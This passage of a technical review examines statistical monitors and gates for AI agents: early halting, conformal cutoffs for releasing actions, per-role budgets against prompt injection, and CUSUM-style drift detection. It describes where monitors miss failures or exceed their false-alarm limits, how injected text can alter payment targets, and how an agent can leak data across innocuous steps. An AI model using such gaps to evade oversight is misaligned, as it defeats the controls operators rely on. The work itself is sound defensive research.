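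Schirmer and colleagues found less benefit from the density ratio. On mathematics problems, one calibrated threshold on the raw score caught about as many failures as the version of E-valuator described here. It also raised the alarm earlier, on average after about half of the solution. The timing comparison may be partly misleading, because each average covers only the failures that the method caught, and a method that also catches harder cases may catch them late. They also used a different verifier. The density ratio probably helps most when a raw score means different things at different steps, since a single threshold can't adjust for that.

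### When halting pays for itself

On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy (49%, down from 57%) while using 84% of the tokens. The other methods that used the verifier's scores directly needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

This is a smaller gain than it sounds. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, derive a simple condition for when early halting lowers the cost per solved task. If $g$ is the share of spending that halting avoids, $m$ is the cost of monitoring as a share of the original spending, and $r$ is the share of successful runs halted, then it must be true that

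$$g>m+r$$

On MATH, $g$ was 16% and $r$ was 14%, so halting was worthwhile only if the verifier cost less than about 2% of the agent's spending.

Monitoring an agent can cost more than running it. Liang and colleagues had language models watch coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The original runs cost $28.44, and GPT-5.6 Sol's checks cost another $33.20. The researchers' own monitor, a group of small models trained on the outcomes of past runs, cost $0.44. It kept 99% of the successful runs and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%, but it caught only 5% of the failures.

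Other cheap monitors have saved more:

- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, learn simple rules about events such as repeated failed actions, and bet on how often the rules fire. On 120 software tasks, their monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones. This saved 34% of the tokens, or about 24% per solved task.
- *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) reports savings of 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens with a 5% target for false alarms.
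- Ruan and colleagues read the agent's internal activations, which are informative from the first round. In their best case, they saved 60% of tokens with a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, and 45% with a target of 95%. The agents were small models in simple environments, and a company that rents a model through an API usually can't see its activations.

The simplest approach is to ask the agent whether it can finish within its budget. In *BAGEN* (2026), stopping whenever the model predicted that it could not saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This approach does not guarantee a limit on errors, but the loss is small compared with the 8 points that E-valuator lost on MATH.

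### Why a calibrated probability is not a halting rule

A verifier is calibrated if, among runs to which it gives a 10% chance of success, 10% succeed. Halting a run when this probability falls below 5% does not guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%, because the false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that score low, while calibration is about how many low-scoring runs succeed.

*E-valuator* illustrates this with a verifier that accurately assigns a 0.5% chance of success to 99% of runs and a 50% chance to the other 1%. Out of 100,000 runs, 495 in the first group and 500 in the second would succeed. A rule that halts any run with a chance of 1% or less would therefore halt about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

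The density ratio corrects for this by including the agent's usual success rate. Suppose the classifier's probabilities are exactly right given all the scores so far. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the test can halt an agent that usually succeeds 90% of the time once its chance of success falls to 31%. If the agent usually succeeds 10% of the time, the test can't halt it until that chance falls to about 0.55%.

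Calibrating the score at each step separately also says nothing about how often a successful run will dip below the cut-off at some point.

These false alarms can do serious damage even when the system tries to correct the agent instead of halting it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that rated failing runs as riskier than successful ones about 94% of the time. When the critic's estimated chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On HotpotQA, undoing actions lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%. Recalibrating the critic's probabilities raised the success rate only to 38.5%.

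They show that intervening helps only if the agent's failure rate exceeds

$$\frac{d}{r+d}$$

where $r$ is now the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and $d$ is the share of successful runs that it derails. In a pilot with household tasks, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so intervention would pay only for an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed about 89% of the time, and in the full test its success rate rose by 2.8 percentage points at best.

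Limiting false alarms over the whole run would help. Apart from chance differences between runs, an intervention can derail only the runs in which it happens, so a 5% limit also keeps $d$ to about 5%. The limit would also reduce the number of rescues, so the designer would still need a pilot to find out whether intervening is worthwhile.

### Missed failures and unfamiliar tasks

E-valuator's null hypothesis is that the run is successful, so the test doesn't limit how many failures it misses. Finishing without an alarm therefore doesn't mean that the test has approved the run.

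The designer can swap the two hypotheses and limit missed failures instead, but then nothing limits false alarms. When Schirmer and colleagues did this with their simpler threshold, missed failures stayed within the limit, but a strict limit caused many false alarms, especially for the stronger agent. The swapped test must also be calibrated on failed runs, which are harder to collect as agents improve. An agent that fails on 10% of tasks would need about 1,160 tasks to produce 116 failures.

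Chen and colleagues prove limits on both error rates for a single monitor, assuming that new runs resemble old ones and that training on different runs would change the monitor little. Their experiment is too small to test either limit well. Three false alarms in 22 successful runs are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 3% to 35%.

The false-alarm rate can far exceed its target when new tasks differ from the calibration tasks. Liang and colleagues set a threshold using 90 successful runs by GPT models on one collection of software tasks, with a 5% target for false alarms. The monitor then halted 1.0% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, but 27.8% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. It ranked failing runs above successful ones about equally well on both, so checking its predictive accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Successful runs were somewhat longer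 on Pro, with a median of 16 steps instead of 13, so the monitor had more chances to raise a false alarm. The scores of successful runs may also have differed on Pro.

The problem did not show up in the cost figures either. On Pro, the monitor lowered the cost per solved task by 24%, because the tasks were expensive and it also stopped 43.5% of the failures. A company that tracked only this cost would see an improvement while losing more than a quarter of its agent's successful work.

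### Predicting harm instead of failure

In all these agent experiments, "failure" means an incorrect answer or an unfinished task. An agent can leak a confidential file and still produce the right answer, and E-valuator would then count halting it as a false alarm. Halting also can't undo what the agent has already done, so an alarm just after an unauthorized payment comes too late to prevent it, although an alarm halfway through a mathematics problem still saves half of the tokens.

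The same kind of threshold can work with labels for harm. When Schirmer and colleagues tested it on harmful text, false alarms stayed within the set limits. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs when the verifier had been trained for that kind of data, but less than 80% in conversations where people tried to provoke a chatbot. The tests did not include agents that take actions.

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) try to predict harmful actions. In their main example, an agent reads customer records, saves some of them to a file, and emails a summary that includes private data. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but together they leak the data.

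Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules convert these into five risk levels, from safe to violated. The researchers treat the sequence of levels as a Markov chain, which means that the next level depends only on the current one. If $P$ is the table of probabilities for moving between levels in one step, the chance of going from level $i$ to a violation within $h$ steps is

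$$\left[P^h\right]_{i,\,\text{violated}}$$

The monitor intervenes when this probability exceeds a threshold. It uses a different table for each of four kinds of task because the risks differ. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level, "mild", had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. The researchers call this a point of no return. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every level.

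The monitor was tested on 72 of 357 runs by Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. Of those 72 runs, 38 contained a violation and 34 did not. The monitor detected 94.7% of the violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs. With so few runs, the monitor's true detection rate could be anywhere from 83% to 99%, and its false alarm rate from 5% to 27%.

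These results may reflect the type of task more than the agent's behavior. Every run in the research and communication category ended in a violation, as did 80% of those in the data-handling category, compared with 3% to 4% of the rest. Across all 357 runs, a rule that flagged every task in those two categories before the agent acted would catch 97% of violations, with 12% false alarms. That is about as good as the monitor, so the experiment doesn't show that following the agent's steps adds much.

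The labels are also crude because they mostly depend on which tools the agent used, not on what it wrote. Sending an email after reading sensitive data counts as a violation even if the agent removed everything private.

SafetyDrift does not guarantee a limit on either error rate. Its probabilities are estimates from a model whose main assumption failed a statistical test, although a version that also used the previous level performed identically. The researchers leave the threshold as a policy choice, and the reported error rates apply only to one threshold on these 72 runs.

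Calibrating the threshold on whole runs could limit the share of violations that happen without a warning, as long as future violations resemble past ones. A designer could record the highest risk that the monitor predicted before the violation in each past violating run, then set the threshold below nearly all of these values. With E-valuator's division of the error budget, a 5% limit would require at least 116 violating runs that weren't used to build the monitor, and SafetyDrift's test set has 38.

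## Which actions can an agent take without review?

The tests so far limit how many unacceptable actions a gate approves, or how many good runs it halts. An operator who lets an agent act alone may care more about the selective risk, which is the share of released actions that turn out to be wrong. Most gates score each proposed action and release those on the right side of a cutoff, which the operator has to choose. In this section, α is the error budget, the highest error rate the operator will accept.

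### Three error rates for one gate

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 200 are unacceptable, and the gate releases 300, of which 40 are unacceptable. The false approval rate is 20% (40 of the 200 unacceptable actions), the error rate over all proposals is 4% (40 of 1,000), and the selective risk is 13.3% (40 of the 300 released actions). If the budget is 10%, the gate meets it when the operator measures errors over all proposals but exceeds it when the operator measures them over released actions only.

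Withholding more actions lowers the error rate over all proposals, even if the gate chooses which ones to withhold at random. A gate that released 300 of these 1,000 actions at random would release about 60 unacceptable ones, which is 6% of all proposals but 20% of released actions. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) found a similar gap when they simulated an older method that limits errors over all proposals. With the limit set at 10%, the error rate was 4.2% over all proposals but 14.7% among released actions (the selective risk).

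A limit on false approvals isn't enough to decide which actions an agent can take without review either. The selective risk, which is the share of approved actions that are unsafe, also depends on what share of proposed actions are unsafe. The SPRT in the running example approves about 0.6% of unsafe payments and 98.1% of safe ones. With the same test and verifier, the selective risk is about 0.01% if 2% of payments are unsafe and about 10% if 95% are.

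### A cutoff from labelled cases

Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues presented in 2024, sets the cutoff using past cases that somebody has labelled. Each of $n$ cases has a risk score $s_i$ and a label $\ell_i$, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not. The method picks the largest cutoff τ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i\le\tau\}\right)\le\alpha$$

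The sum counts the harmful cases that the cutoff would have released. With 1,000 cases and a 5% budget, the cutoff may release at most 49 harmful ones. The extra 1 in the formula represents the next action, which the method counts as harmful and released because its outcome is still unknown.

The formula guarantees that the next proposed action will be both harmful and released with probability at most α, averaged over the calibration samples the designer might have drawn. This requires the calibration cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. The new action is then equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ cases, and the formula keeps the harmful releases among them within the budget. An agent's actions may not be exchangeable, because each step depends on earlier ones and the software around the agent keeps changing.

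*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. One model scores the risk of each proposed action, and the action runs only if its score is below a calibrated cutoff. A second model handles withheld actions by aborting, prompting the user to confirm, or sending the action back for the agent to reconsider.

The paper describes a 1% budget as keeping harmful actions to 1% of autonomous actions, but its formula divides the number of harmful actions that ran by the number of all proposed actions. On its set of 150 harmful phone tasks, harmful actions that ran made up 4.37% of all steps and 5.34% of the steps that ran. The two rates are close because the gate let about 80% of steps run. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover these tasks because they were written separately from the calibration data.

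The comparison with other systems is hard to use. CORA leads on "goal achievement rate" with 79.8%, but this is defined as only the share of steps that ran. For GPT-5, the reported harm rate is 0.40% among all steps and 0.34% among those that ran. These can't both be right, because the second rate divides the same number of harmful steps by a smaller total.

A separate test on 1,075 actions is more informative. With a 5% budget, the calibrated cutoff was 0.952. At that cutoff, 90% of actions ran, and 2.4% of all actions did harm. Feng and colleagues consider this better than any of the hand-picked cutoffs they tried, because it released the most actions while staying within the budget. But it released only ten more actions than a cutoff of 0.9 did, and six of those ten were harmful. Conformal risk control releases as many actions as the budget allows, without weighing whether the last few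 are worth their expected loss.

### What an average can hide

A single budget for all actions can also hide a high error rate in one kind of action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem within single tool calls. An agent paying an invoice fills in several fields, such as an amount and an account. Text from an email may properly influence the body of a reply, but it should never decide which account receives the money. The paper assigns each field a role, such as content, target (the recipient or account) or credential, and calls a field violated when untrusted text changes it against the user's intent.

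If a role makes up a fraction $p_r$ of all fields, a budget of α over all fields limits that role's violation rate only to

$$V(r)\le\frac{\alpha}{p_r}$$

Target fields made up about 12% of all fields in the data, so a 1% violation budget across all fields could allow violations in about 8% of target fields. A designer who could see only the overall rate would have to hold it to 0.12% to guarantee a rate of at most 1% for target fields. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through untrusted text, a gate with a 10% overall budget let through violations in only 2.9% of fields, but these included every target field under attack.

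The remedy is to run the conformal formula separately for each role. Each role then needs enough labelled examples, because the smallest budget the formula can meet is $1/(n_r+1)$, where $n_r$ is the number of examples for that role. A 1% budget needs at least 99 examples. Rahman and colleagues had 145 to 531 target fields per model but at most 22 credential fields, so they pooled credentials with targets and commands. The original problem remains within that pool, and the certificate gives little assurance about credentials alone.

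In replays of recorded runs from six models, separate cutoffs for each role reduced successful attacks from 39.7% to zero. Completed tasks also fell, from 35.1% to 9.9% when the gate rejected flagged calls and to 25.2% when it restored trusted values instead. With rejection, a simpler fixed cutoff let 2.1% of attacks succeed and 27.2% of tasks finish. Most of the robustness came from treating roles separately. On new attacks and models, without recalibration, fixed cutoffs for each role stayed within a 2% target budget as reliably as conformal cutoffs.

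The violation rate counts all fields of a role, including those nobody attacked. In the tests, 85% to 94% of target fields were attacked. If attackers reached only one target field in 1,000, a gate that let every attack through would still meet a 0.1% limit. Calibrating on attacked fields alone avoids this problem and limits false approvals as earlier sections define them.

### Budgets that no cutoff can meet

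Some budgets are out of reach for any gate. Suppose an agent's proposals are wrong at a rate μ that is higher than α, and the gate releases a fraction $p$ of them. If the gate meets the budget, wrong releases make up at most $\alpha p$ of all proposals. Wrong actions among those withheld make up at most $1-p$. Together they must account for μ, so

$$1-p\ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this inequality as a check before any calibration. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, the models were wrong 80.4% of the time. With a 10% error budget, even a gate that can tell right from wrong perfectly must withhold at least 78.2% of the answers. If the score carries no information, released answers are wrong at the rate μ however few there are, so the gate can meet the budget only by withholding everything.

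Real scores fall between these cases. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and budget, with budgets up to 20%. The best method certified a cutoff in 80 of them, none on NQ Open. Data extraction into a fixed format, where the average error was 3.3%, needed no withholding. Raising the budget to 40% allowed certified cutoffs in 13% of the question-answering combinations, but few people would let an agent act with a budget that high. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and are well behind today's best, so current agents will often start from a lower μ.

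Even when an agent's error rate is low, proving it can take many cases. To show with 90% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%, the simplest bound Kotte tested needs about 15,000 released calibration cases without an error. A betting test like the one described earlier needs about 460 such cases, given the paper's cap on the size of each bet.

### Testing every cutoff at once

Conformal risk control sets a cutoff once, before deployment, whereas Khosravi and Huo set it during deployment and update it after every answer. Their example is a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model and retrains it weekly. Under the hospital's contract, the share of released answers that fail a rule-based check may never exceed 5%. Conformal calibration doesn't fit this case well because the retraining breaks exchangeability and the contract concerns this hospital's answers rather than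 an average over samples.

Their method runs one e-process for each of $m$ candidate cutoffs. A lower score means more confidence, so cutoff $q$ would release an answer with a score of at most $q$. The null hypothesis for $q$ is that the cutoff is unsafe, meaning that the answers it would release fail at a rate of at least α, given everything seen so far. Let $A_t(q)$ be 1 if cutoff $q$ would release answer $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $F_t$ be 1 if the verifier fails the answer. The update is

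$$E_t(q)=E_{t-1}(q)\,\bigl[1-\lambda_t(q)\,A_t(q)\,(F_t-\alpha)\bigr]$$

where $\lambda_t(q)$ is the size of the bet. An answer that passes multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda\alpha$, one that fails multiplies it by $1-\lambda(1-\alpha)$, and one that the cutoff would withhold leaves it unchanged.

A cutoff is certified when its wealth reaches $2m/\delta$. With 15 cutoffs and δ at 10%, this threshold is 300. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever certifying any unsafe cutoff is at most 5%. The gate uses the most permissive certified cutoff, and releases nothing if no cutoff is certified.

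The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The model and the score must be fixed before each outcome arrives, so retraining can happen only between answers.
- A more permissive cutoff must have a failure rate at least as high as a stricter one.
- A cutoff that is safe when certified must stay safe. If the model might get worse, a second version of the method discards all certificates at scheduled times and starts again, which costs roughly 100 to 400 answers each time.

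Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the selective risk $R_T$ satisfies the following at every time $T$ at once:

$$R_T\le\alpha+c_1\sqrt{\frac{g_T}{N_T}}+c_2\frac{g_T}{N_T},\qquad g_T=\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+\ln\ln(eN_T+e)$$

Here $N_T$ is the number of answers released so far, and the theorem leaves the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ unspecified. Some allowance above α is unavoidable, because if the first released answer is wrong, the error rate at that moment is 100%. But even a simpler bound that holds at only one moment lets the error rate exceed α by 4.8 percentage points after 500 releases, and by about one point after 10,000. The hospital's error rate could therefore stay above the contract's 5% limit for a long time without contradicting the theorem. With δ at 10%, as in the experiments, the stated probability is only 80%.

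### How long certification takes

Let η be the safety margin, the average amount by which $A_t(q)(F_t-\alpha)$ falls below zero. Khosravi and Huo prove that a suitable fixed bet certifies a safe cutoff within an average of

$$\frac{4\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta_q}+1\right)}{\eta^2}$$

answers, where $\delta_q$ is the error allowance for that cutoff. They also prove that any valid test needs a number proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)/\eta^2$, by the same argument that gives the minimum number of checks for Wald's test. The two results match in how the time grows as the margin shrinks.

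The upper and lower bounds can still be far apart in practice. With a 5% budget, a true failure rate of 2% and a cutoff that releases everything, the upper bound is about 30,000 answers and the lower bound about 470. The paper's betting rule sets each bet from the average result so far, divided by $(1-\alpha)^2$, which makes the bets very small when the budget is small. The rule would take about 5,800 answers in this example, while always betting the largest amount it permits would take about 490. With a 30% budget, the rule was nearly as fast as the best fixed bet in the paper's simulations (337 rounds against 317), so the weakness appears only at the strict budgets that matter most for agents.

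### What the method released

The main experiments used eight sets of questions with known answers and six budgets from 5% to 30%. The table gives some results, each at the budget the paper uses for its main comparison.

| Questions | Budget | Errors with no gate | Answers released | Errors among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 20% | 31.5% | 39.4% | 11.4% |
| TAT-QA (financial tables) | 20% | 25.7% | 49.9% | 8.2% |
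| CaseHOLD (case law) | 25% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 20.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 10% | 10.0% | 56.2% | 7.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5% | 5.0% | 71.7% | 2.6% |

Khosravi and Huo report no violations in 480 streams. Standard conformal risk control had none either, but it released nothing in 26 of the 48 combinations of question set and budget. However, each stream repeated the same test questions 30 times in shuffled order. Each GSM8K stream, for example, had 31,650 rounds but only 1,055 different questions. The method therefore certified its cutoffs on the same questions it went on to answer.

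Their method also released nothing in 15 of the 48 combinations, including seven of the eight question sets at the 5% budget. This was often the right choice. On MedQA, the lowest error rate it achieved at any budget was 11.4%, so releasing nothing was its best option at 5% and 10%. The clearest case is an experiment with 4,000 medical questions in which the model was retrained as it went. At a 20% budget, the method released nothing, and every method that did release answers exceeded the limit in all 20 streams.

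On TAT-QA, the method probably released nothing at a 10% error budget because the stream ended too soon, although Khosravi and Huo say that no valid cutoff existed whenever it refused. At larger budgets, it used a cutoff that released about half of the answers with an error rate of 8.2%. Because that rate is so close to 10%, the betting rule needs about 15,000 answers that the cutoff would release, and the stream contained only about 8,500 such answers.

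"No violations" can still include error rates above the budget. In a live experiment on competition mathematics with a 40% budget, the running error rate reached 57.7% in one stream, but this didn't count as a violation because the criterion included the theorem's extra allowance. Yet a fixed cutoff was counted as violating the limit in 12 of 20 streams, even though its running error rate never rose above 44.4%. It is hard to see how one criterion could produce both results.

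The same experiment shows that here, too, an average can hide poor results on hard problems. The method released 88% of its answers to the easiest problems, and 11% of those were wrong. It released only 6% of its answers to the hardest problems, but 49% of those were wrong.

### How the gate learns about actions it withheld

The method runs the verifier on every answer, including those it withholds. Without the results for withheld answers, it would never gather evidence for a cutoff more permissive than the current one, and a gate that started with no certified cutoff would never release anything.

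If the verifier can check an answer before release, the operator could block every answer that fails, and the selective risk, as the verifier measures it, would be zero without any statistics. In the experiments this would have added little delay, since a check took 59 microseconds and generating an answer took about 17 seconds. The method is useful only when the verdict comes too late or waiting for it is impractical, as when a person audits answers the next day.

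Khosravi and Huo let the operator check a random fraction of answers and give each result more weight. In one test, checking 10% of answers instead of all of them delayed the first certificate from 70 to 705 rounds, about the tenfold increase they predicted. The running error rate also crossed the limit in 6 of 20 streams, compared with 1 of 20 under full checking.

Many agent actions can't be checked this way, because a blocked payment often has no outcome to grade, whereas a withheld medical answer can still be graded. Kotte proves that if outcomes are available only for released actions, and conditions may change in any way, no procedure that ever releases anything can guarantee its selective risk at all times. Designers must therefore either use an estimate, made before the release decision, of what a withheld action would have done, or assume that conditions change slowly.

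The certificate also covers only the verifier's verdicts. If a verifier misses 30% of failures and never raises a false alarm, a measured failure rate of 5% means a true rate of about 7.1%. The verifier in the running example also flags 10% of safe actions, so no cutoff could meet a 5% budget even if every action were safe. Khosravi and Huo leave fallible verifiers, such as language models acting as judges, as an open problem.

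### Deliberating until a bound permits action

A gate can also examine a doubtful case further before withholding it. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system either acts on the leading answer or continues the debate. If it still can't act after the fourth round, it escalates the question to a person.

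The system summarizes the debate so far by two numbers, the average probability that the models give the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up. It then finds the $k$ most similar past debates at the same round and calculates how often the leading answer was right. From this share, $\hat q_{t,k}$, it subtracts an allowance $b_{t,k}$ for differences between those debates and the current one, and a margin for chance:

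$$L_t=\max_k\left[\hat q_{t,k}-b_{t,k}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(TK/\delta)}{2k}}\,\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $K$ the number of values tried for $k$. It acts when $L_t$ reaches $1-\alpha$. The three models may share mistakes without invalidating the bound, because the system compares whole debates with known answers and never multiplies the models' votes as if they were independent.

The total budget is $\delta+\alpha+\varepsilon$, where δ covers an unlucky calibration sample and ε covers whatever the two-number summary leaves out. Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of acting and being wrong stays within this total if the allowances $b_{t,k}$ and ε are large enough. Their diagnostics can reveal that an allowance is too small but can't prove that it is large enough. In the experiments, they set ε at 2% and δ at 3%.

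This total is again a rate over all cases. Among the cases where the system acts, the error rate is limited only to

$$\alpha+\varepsilon+\frac{\delta}{p_{\text{act}}}$$

where $p_{\text{act}}$ is the share of cases it acts on. With a total budget of 15%, the limit is about 16% if the system acts on 77% of cases, but 42% if it acts on 10%.

The system can never act when the total error budget is below about 12.6%, even if all 512 similar debates ended in the right answer. It compares each debate with at most 512 others, so the margin for chance is at least 7.6 percentage points, and δ and ε add another 5. On ARC-Challenge, the debate's final answer is wrong only about 5% of the time, so acting on every question would already meet a 12.6% budget.

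The system acted on up to 84% of cases, was up to 96% accurate on those, and mostly deferred on the hardest question sets. Wang and colleagues emphasize that it used only 9% to 12% of its error budget where it was active, but they had chosen each budget to keep use at or below 10% on training data. They tried multiples of the task's error rate, up to five times that rate, and kept the one that allowed the most automation within that limit. They also found that an ordinary confidence cutoff, tuned separately for each task, could reach similar accuracy at the same level of automation.

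## How is a change for the worse detected after approval?

An approval test measures how an agent behaves during the test, so the result applies to later work only as long as the agent keeps behaving the same way. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists what can drift after release: user prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback, and the refusal policy.

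Change detection is the branch of sequential analysis that deals with this problem. It assumes that the observations follow one pattern up to some unknown moment and a different pattern after it. The tester wants an alarm soon after that moment and few alarms before it. After each observation, a change detector either raises an alarm or continues, whereas Wald's test can also approve.

### A running total with a floor

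The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It adds up log likelihood ratios as Wald's test does, here with "worse" on top so that positive evidence favors a change, but it never lets the total fall below zero:

$$S_n=\max\left(0,\ S_{n-1}+\ln\frac{P(x_n\mid\text{worse})}{P(x_n\mid\text{as approved})}\right),\qquad S_0=0$$

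The alarm goes off when $S_n$ reaches a threshold $h$.

Suppose an agent earned standing permission with a pass rate of 90%, and the operator wants to know if the rate falls to two-thirds. A failed task is 3.33 times as probable after the fall as before it, so it adds ln 3.33, or 1.2. A passed task subtracts 0.3. With the threshold at 4.5, a short run might look like this:

| Task | Result | Running total |
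|---|---|---|
| 1 | fail | 1.2 |
| 2 | pass | 0.9 |
| 3 | pass | 0.6 |
| 4 | pass | 0.3 |
| 5 | pass | 0 |
| 6 | pass | 0 |
| 7 | fail | 1.2 |
| 8 | fail | 2.4 |
| 9 | pass | 2.1 |
| 10 | fail | 3.3 |
| 11 | fail | 4.5 (alarm) |

The floor at zero keeps a good record from delaying the alarm. While the agent passes 90% of its tasks, a total without the floor would fall by an average of 0.15 per task, reaching about −30 after 200 tasks. If the agent then got worse, the total would rise by only 0.2 per task and take about 170 tasks to reach the alarm threshold of 4.5. With the floor, the total never has to rise by more than 4.5 to trigger the alarm.

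With the floor, the operator also does not need to guess when the change happened. $S_n$ equals the largest log likelihood ratio over all possible starting points, so the rule tests every possible moment of change at once.

### False alarms against delay

The average run length is the average number of observations before a false alarm if nothing changes. The detection delay is the average number of observations between a change and the alarm. An exact calculation for the rule above gives an average run length of about 900 tasks and a delay of about 20 tasks, of which six or seven fail. If the pass rate falls only to 80%, the delay is about 68 tasks. Raising the threshold by 1.2 makes false alarms about 3.3 times rarer and lengthens the 20-task delay by about six tasks.

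In 1971 Gary Lorden, whose 2-SPRT appeared earlier, set out the first theory of the best trade-off in the worst case. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts, Lorden considered all rules with an average run length of at least γ and compared their worst-case average delay. For large γ, that delay can't be much shorter than

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

where $D$ is the average evidence per observation after the change, 0.2 in the example. CUSUM approaches this limit as γ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved a stronger result, that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule with the same average run length, whatever that length is. The worst case covers every possible moment of change and every possible record before it, as *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) explains.

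Lorden's formula often overestimates the detection delay at ordinary run lengths. With γ at 900, it gives 34 tasks, but the rule in the example needs only 20. Moustakides's result is exact, but it applies only to independent observations that follow one fixed distribution before the change and another after it, as *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) explains. The designer also has to know both distributions. An agent's tasks vary in difficulty, and nobody knows in advance how much worse the agent will get, so the theorem is a guide to what a good rule looks like but doesn't guarantee how well the rule will perform.

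### Rare false alarms or almost none

An average run length of 900 tasks limits how often false alarms happen, but at least one is still likely over a long deployment. With the rule above, about two-thirds of unchanged agents would set off a false alarm within 1,000 tasks, and nearly all would within 10,000.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows how to limit the frequency of false alarms without knowing the exact distributions. At every task, a new bettor joins with 1 unit of money and bets that the agent has just got worse. The detector adds up the money all the bettors have and raises an alarm when the total reaches $A$. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the total after $n$ tasks averages at most $n$. The detector therefore runs for at least $A$ tasks on average before a false alarm.

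The same threshold limits the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ tasks to $m/A$ (Saha and Ramdas, 2026, *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*). To keep that chance to 5% over 1,000 tasks, an operator would set $A$ at 20,000. An alarm would then require evidence of ln 20,000, or 9.9, which takes about 50 tasks to collect at 0.2 per task.

Detection takes longer when the limit is on the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, because all the bettors, however late they join, must share a single unit of money. With the shares that Saha and Ramdas suggest, the bettor who joins at task 1,000 gets about 1/100,000 of it. That bettor has to multiply this stake by about two million to reach 20, the usual threshold for a 5% limit, which takes a little over 70 tasks. The extra delay grows with the logarithm of how long the agent had behaved well.

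Under the strict limit, the average detection delay is infinite if the agent's normal conduct isn't known in advance. An agent that has always failed a third of its tasks hasn't changed, so the detector must have at least a 95% probability of never raising an alarm about it. An agent that changes to that failure rate can, by chance, produce an early record that looks the same, so some changes never trigger an alarm. Saha and Ramdas instead give a delay that the detector achieves with high probability.

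The choice of limit on false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. One false alarm every few thousand tasks is tolerable if a person then reviews some recent tasks, but if an alarm permanently ends the agent's permission, the operator should care about the chance of even one.

*Who Drifted* (2026) tests ways to tell whether falling scores mean that an AI system has changed or that the model judging it has. A standard significance test, repeated after every observation without correction, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. In up to 16 of 60 streams, its alarm came before the change, so some of its apparent successes were not real detections. An e-process raised false alarms on 3% and still caught 97% of the changes in the first dataset and 83% to 100% in the second.

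### How late the alarms come for language models

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies this theory within a single answer. A hallucination here is a passage that the model makes up, and the detector should raise an alarm soon after its first token (a word or part of a word). Itkin estimates that each hallucinated token carries 3.5 units of evidence. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of (ln 100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

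The fastest detector, a small recurrent network whose scores feed a CUSUM, took an average of 11.5 tokens to detect a hallucination, counting only the 24% it caught. No detector Itkin compared caught more than 40% of hallucinations at this false-alarm rate. If a missed hallucination counts as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens.

These delays are long relative to a hallucinated passage, which lasts about 11 tokens on average, so even a successful alarm tends to arrive as the passage ends. The answers in the dataset are about 120 tokens long, so one false alarm per 100 tokens is roughly one per accurate answer.

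Most of the gap comes from the scores, not from how the detector adds them up. The network's score carries only 0.78 units of evidence per token instead of 3.5, which alone raises the predicted delay to 5.9 tokens. Itkin tried recalibrating the score, adding features and changing the training objective, but none helped much. Replacing a simple linear score with a better one cut the delay from 30.8 tokens to 17.9, while accumulating the better score with a CUSUM saved only another 4.5. In *Amplify, Don't Create*, Corll (2026) reaches the same general conclusion for agents, that accumulation can amplify weak signals from individual steps but can't create a signal the scores lack.

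### Looking closer before the alarm

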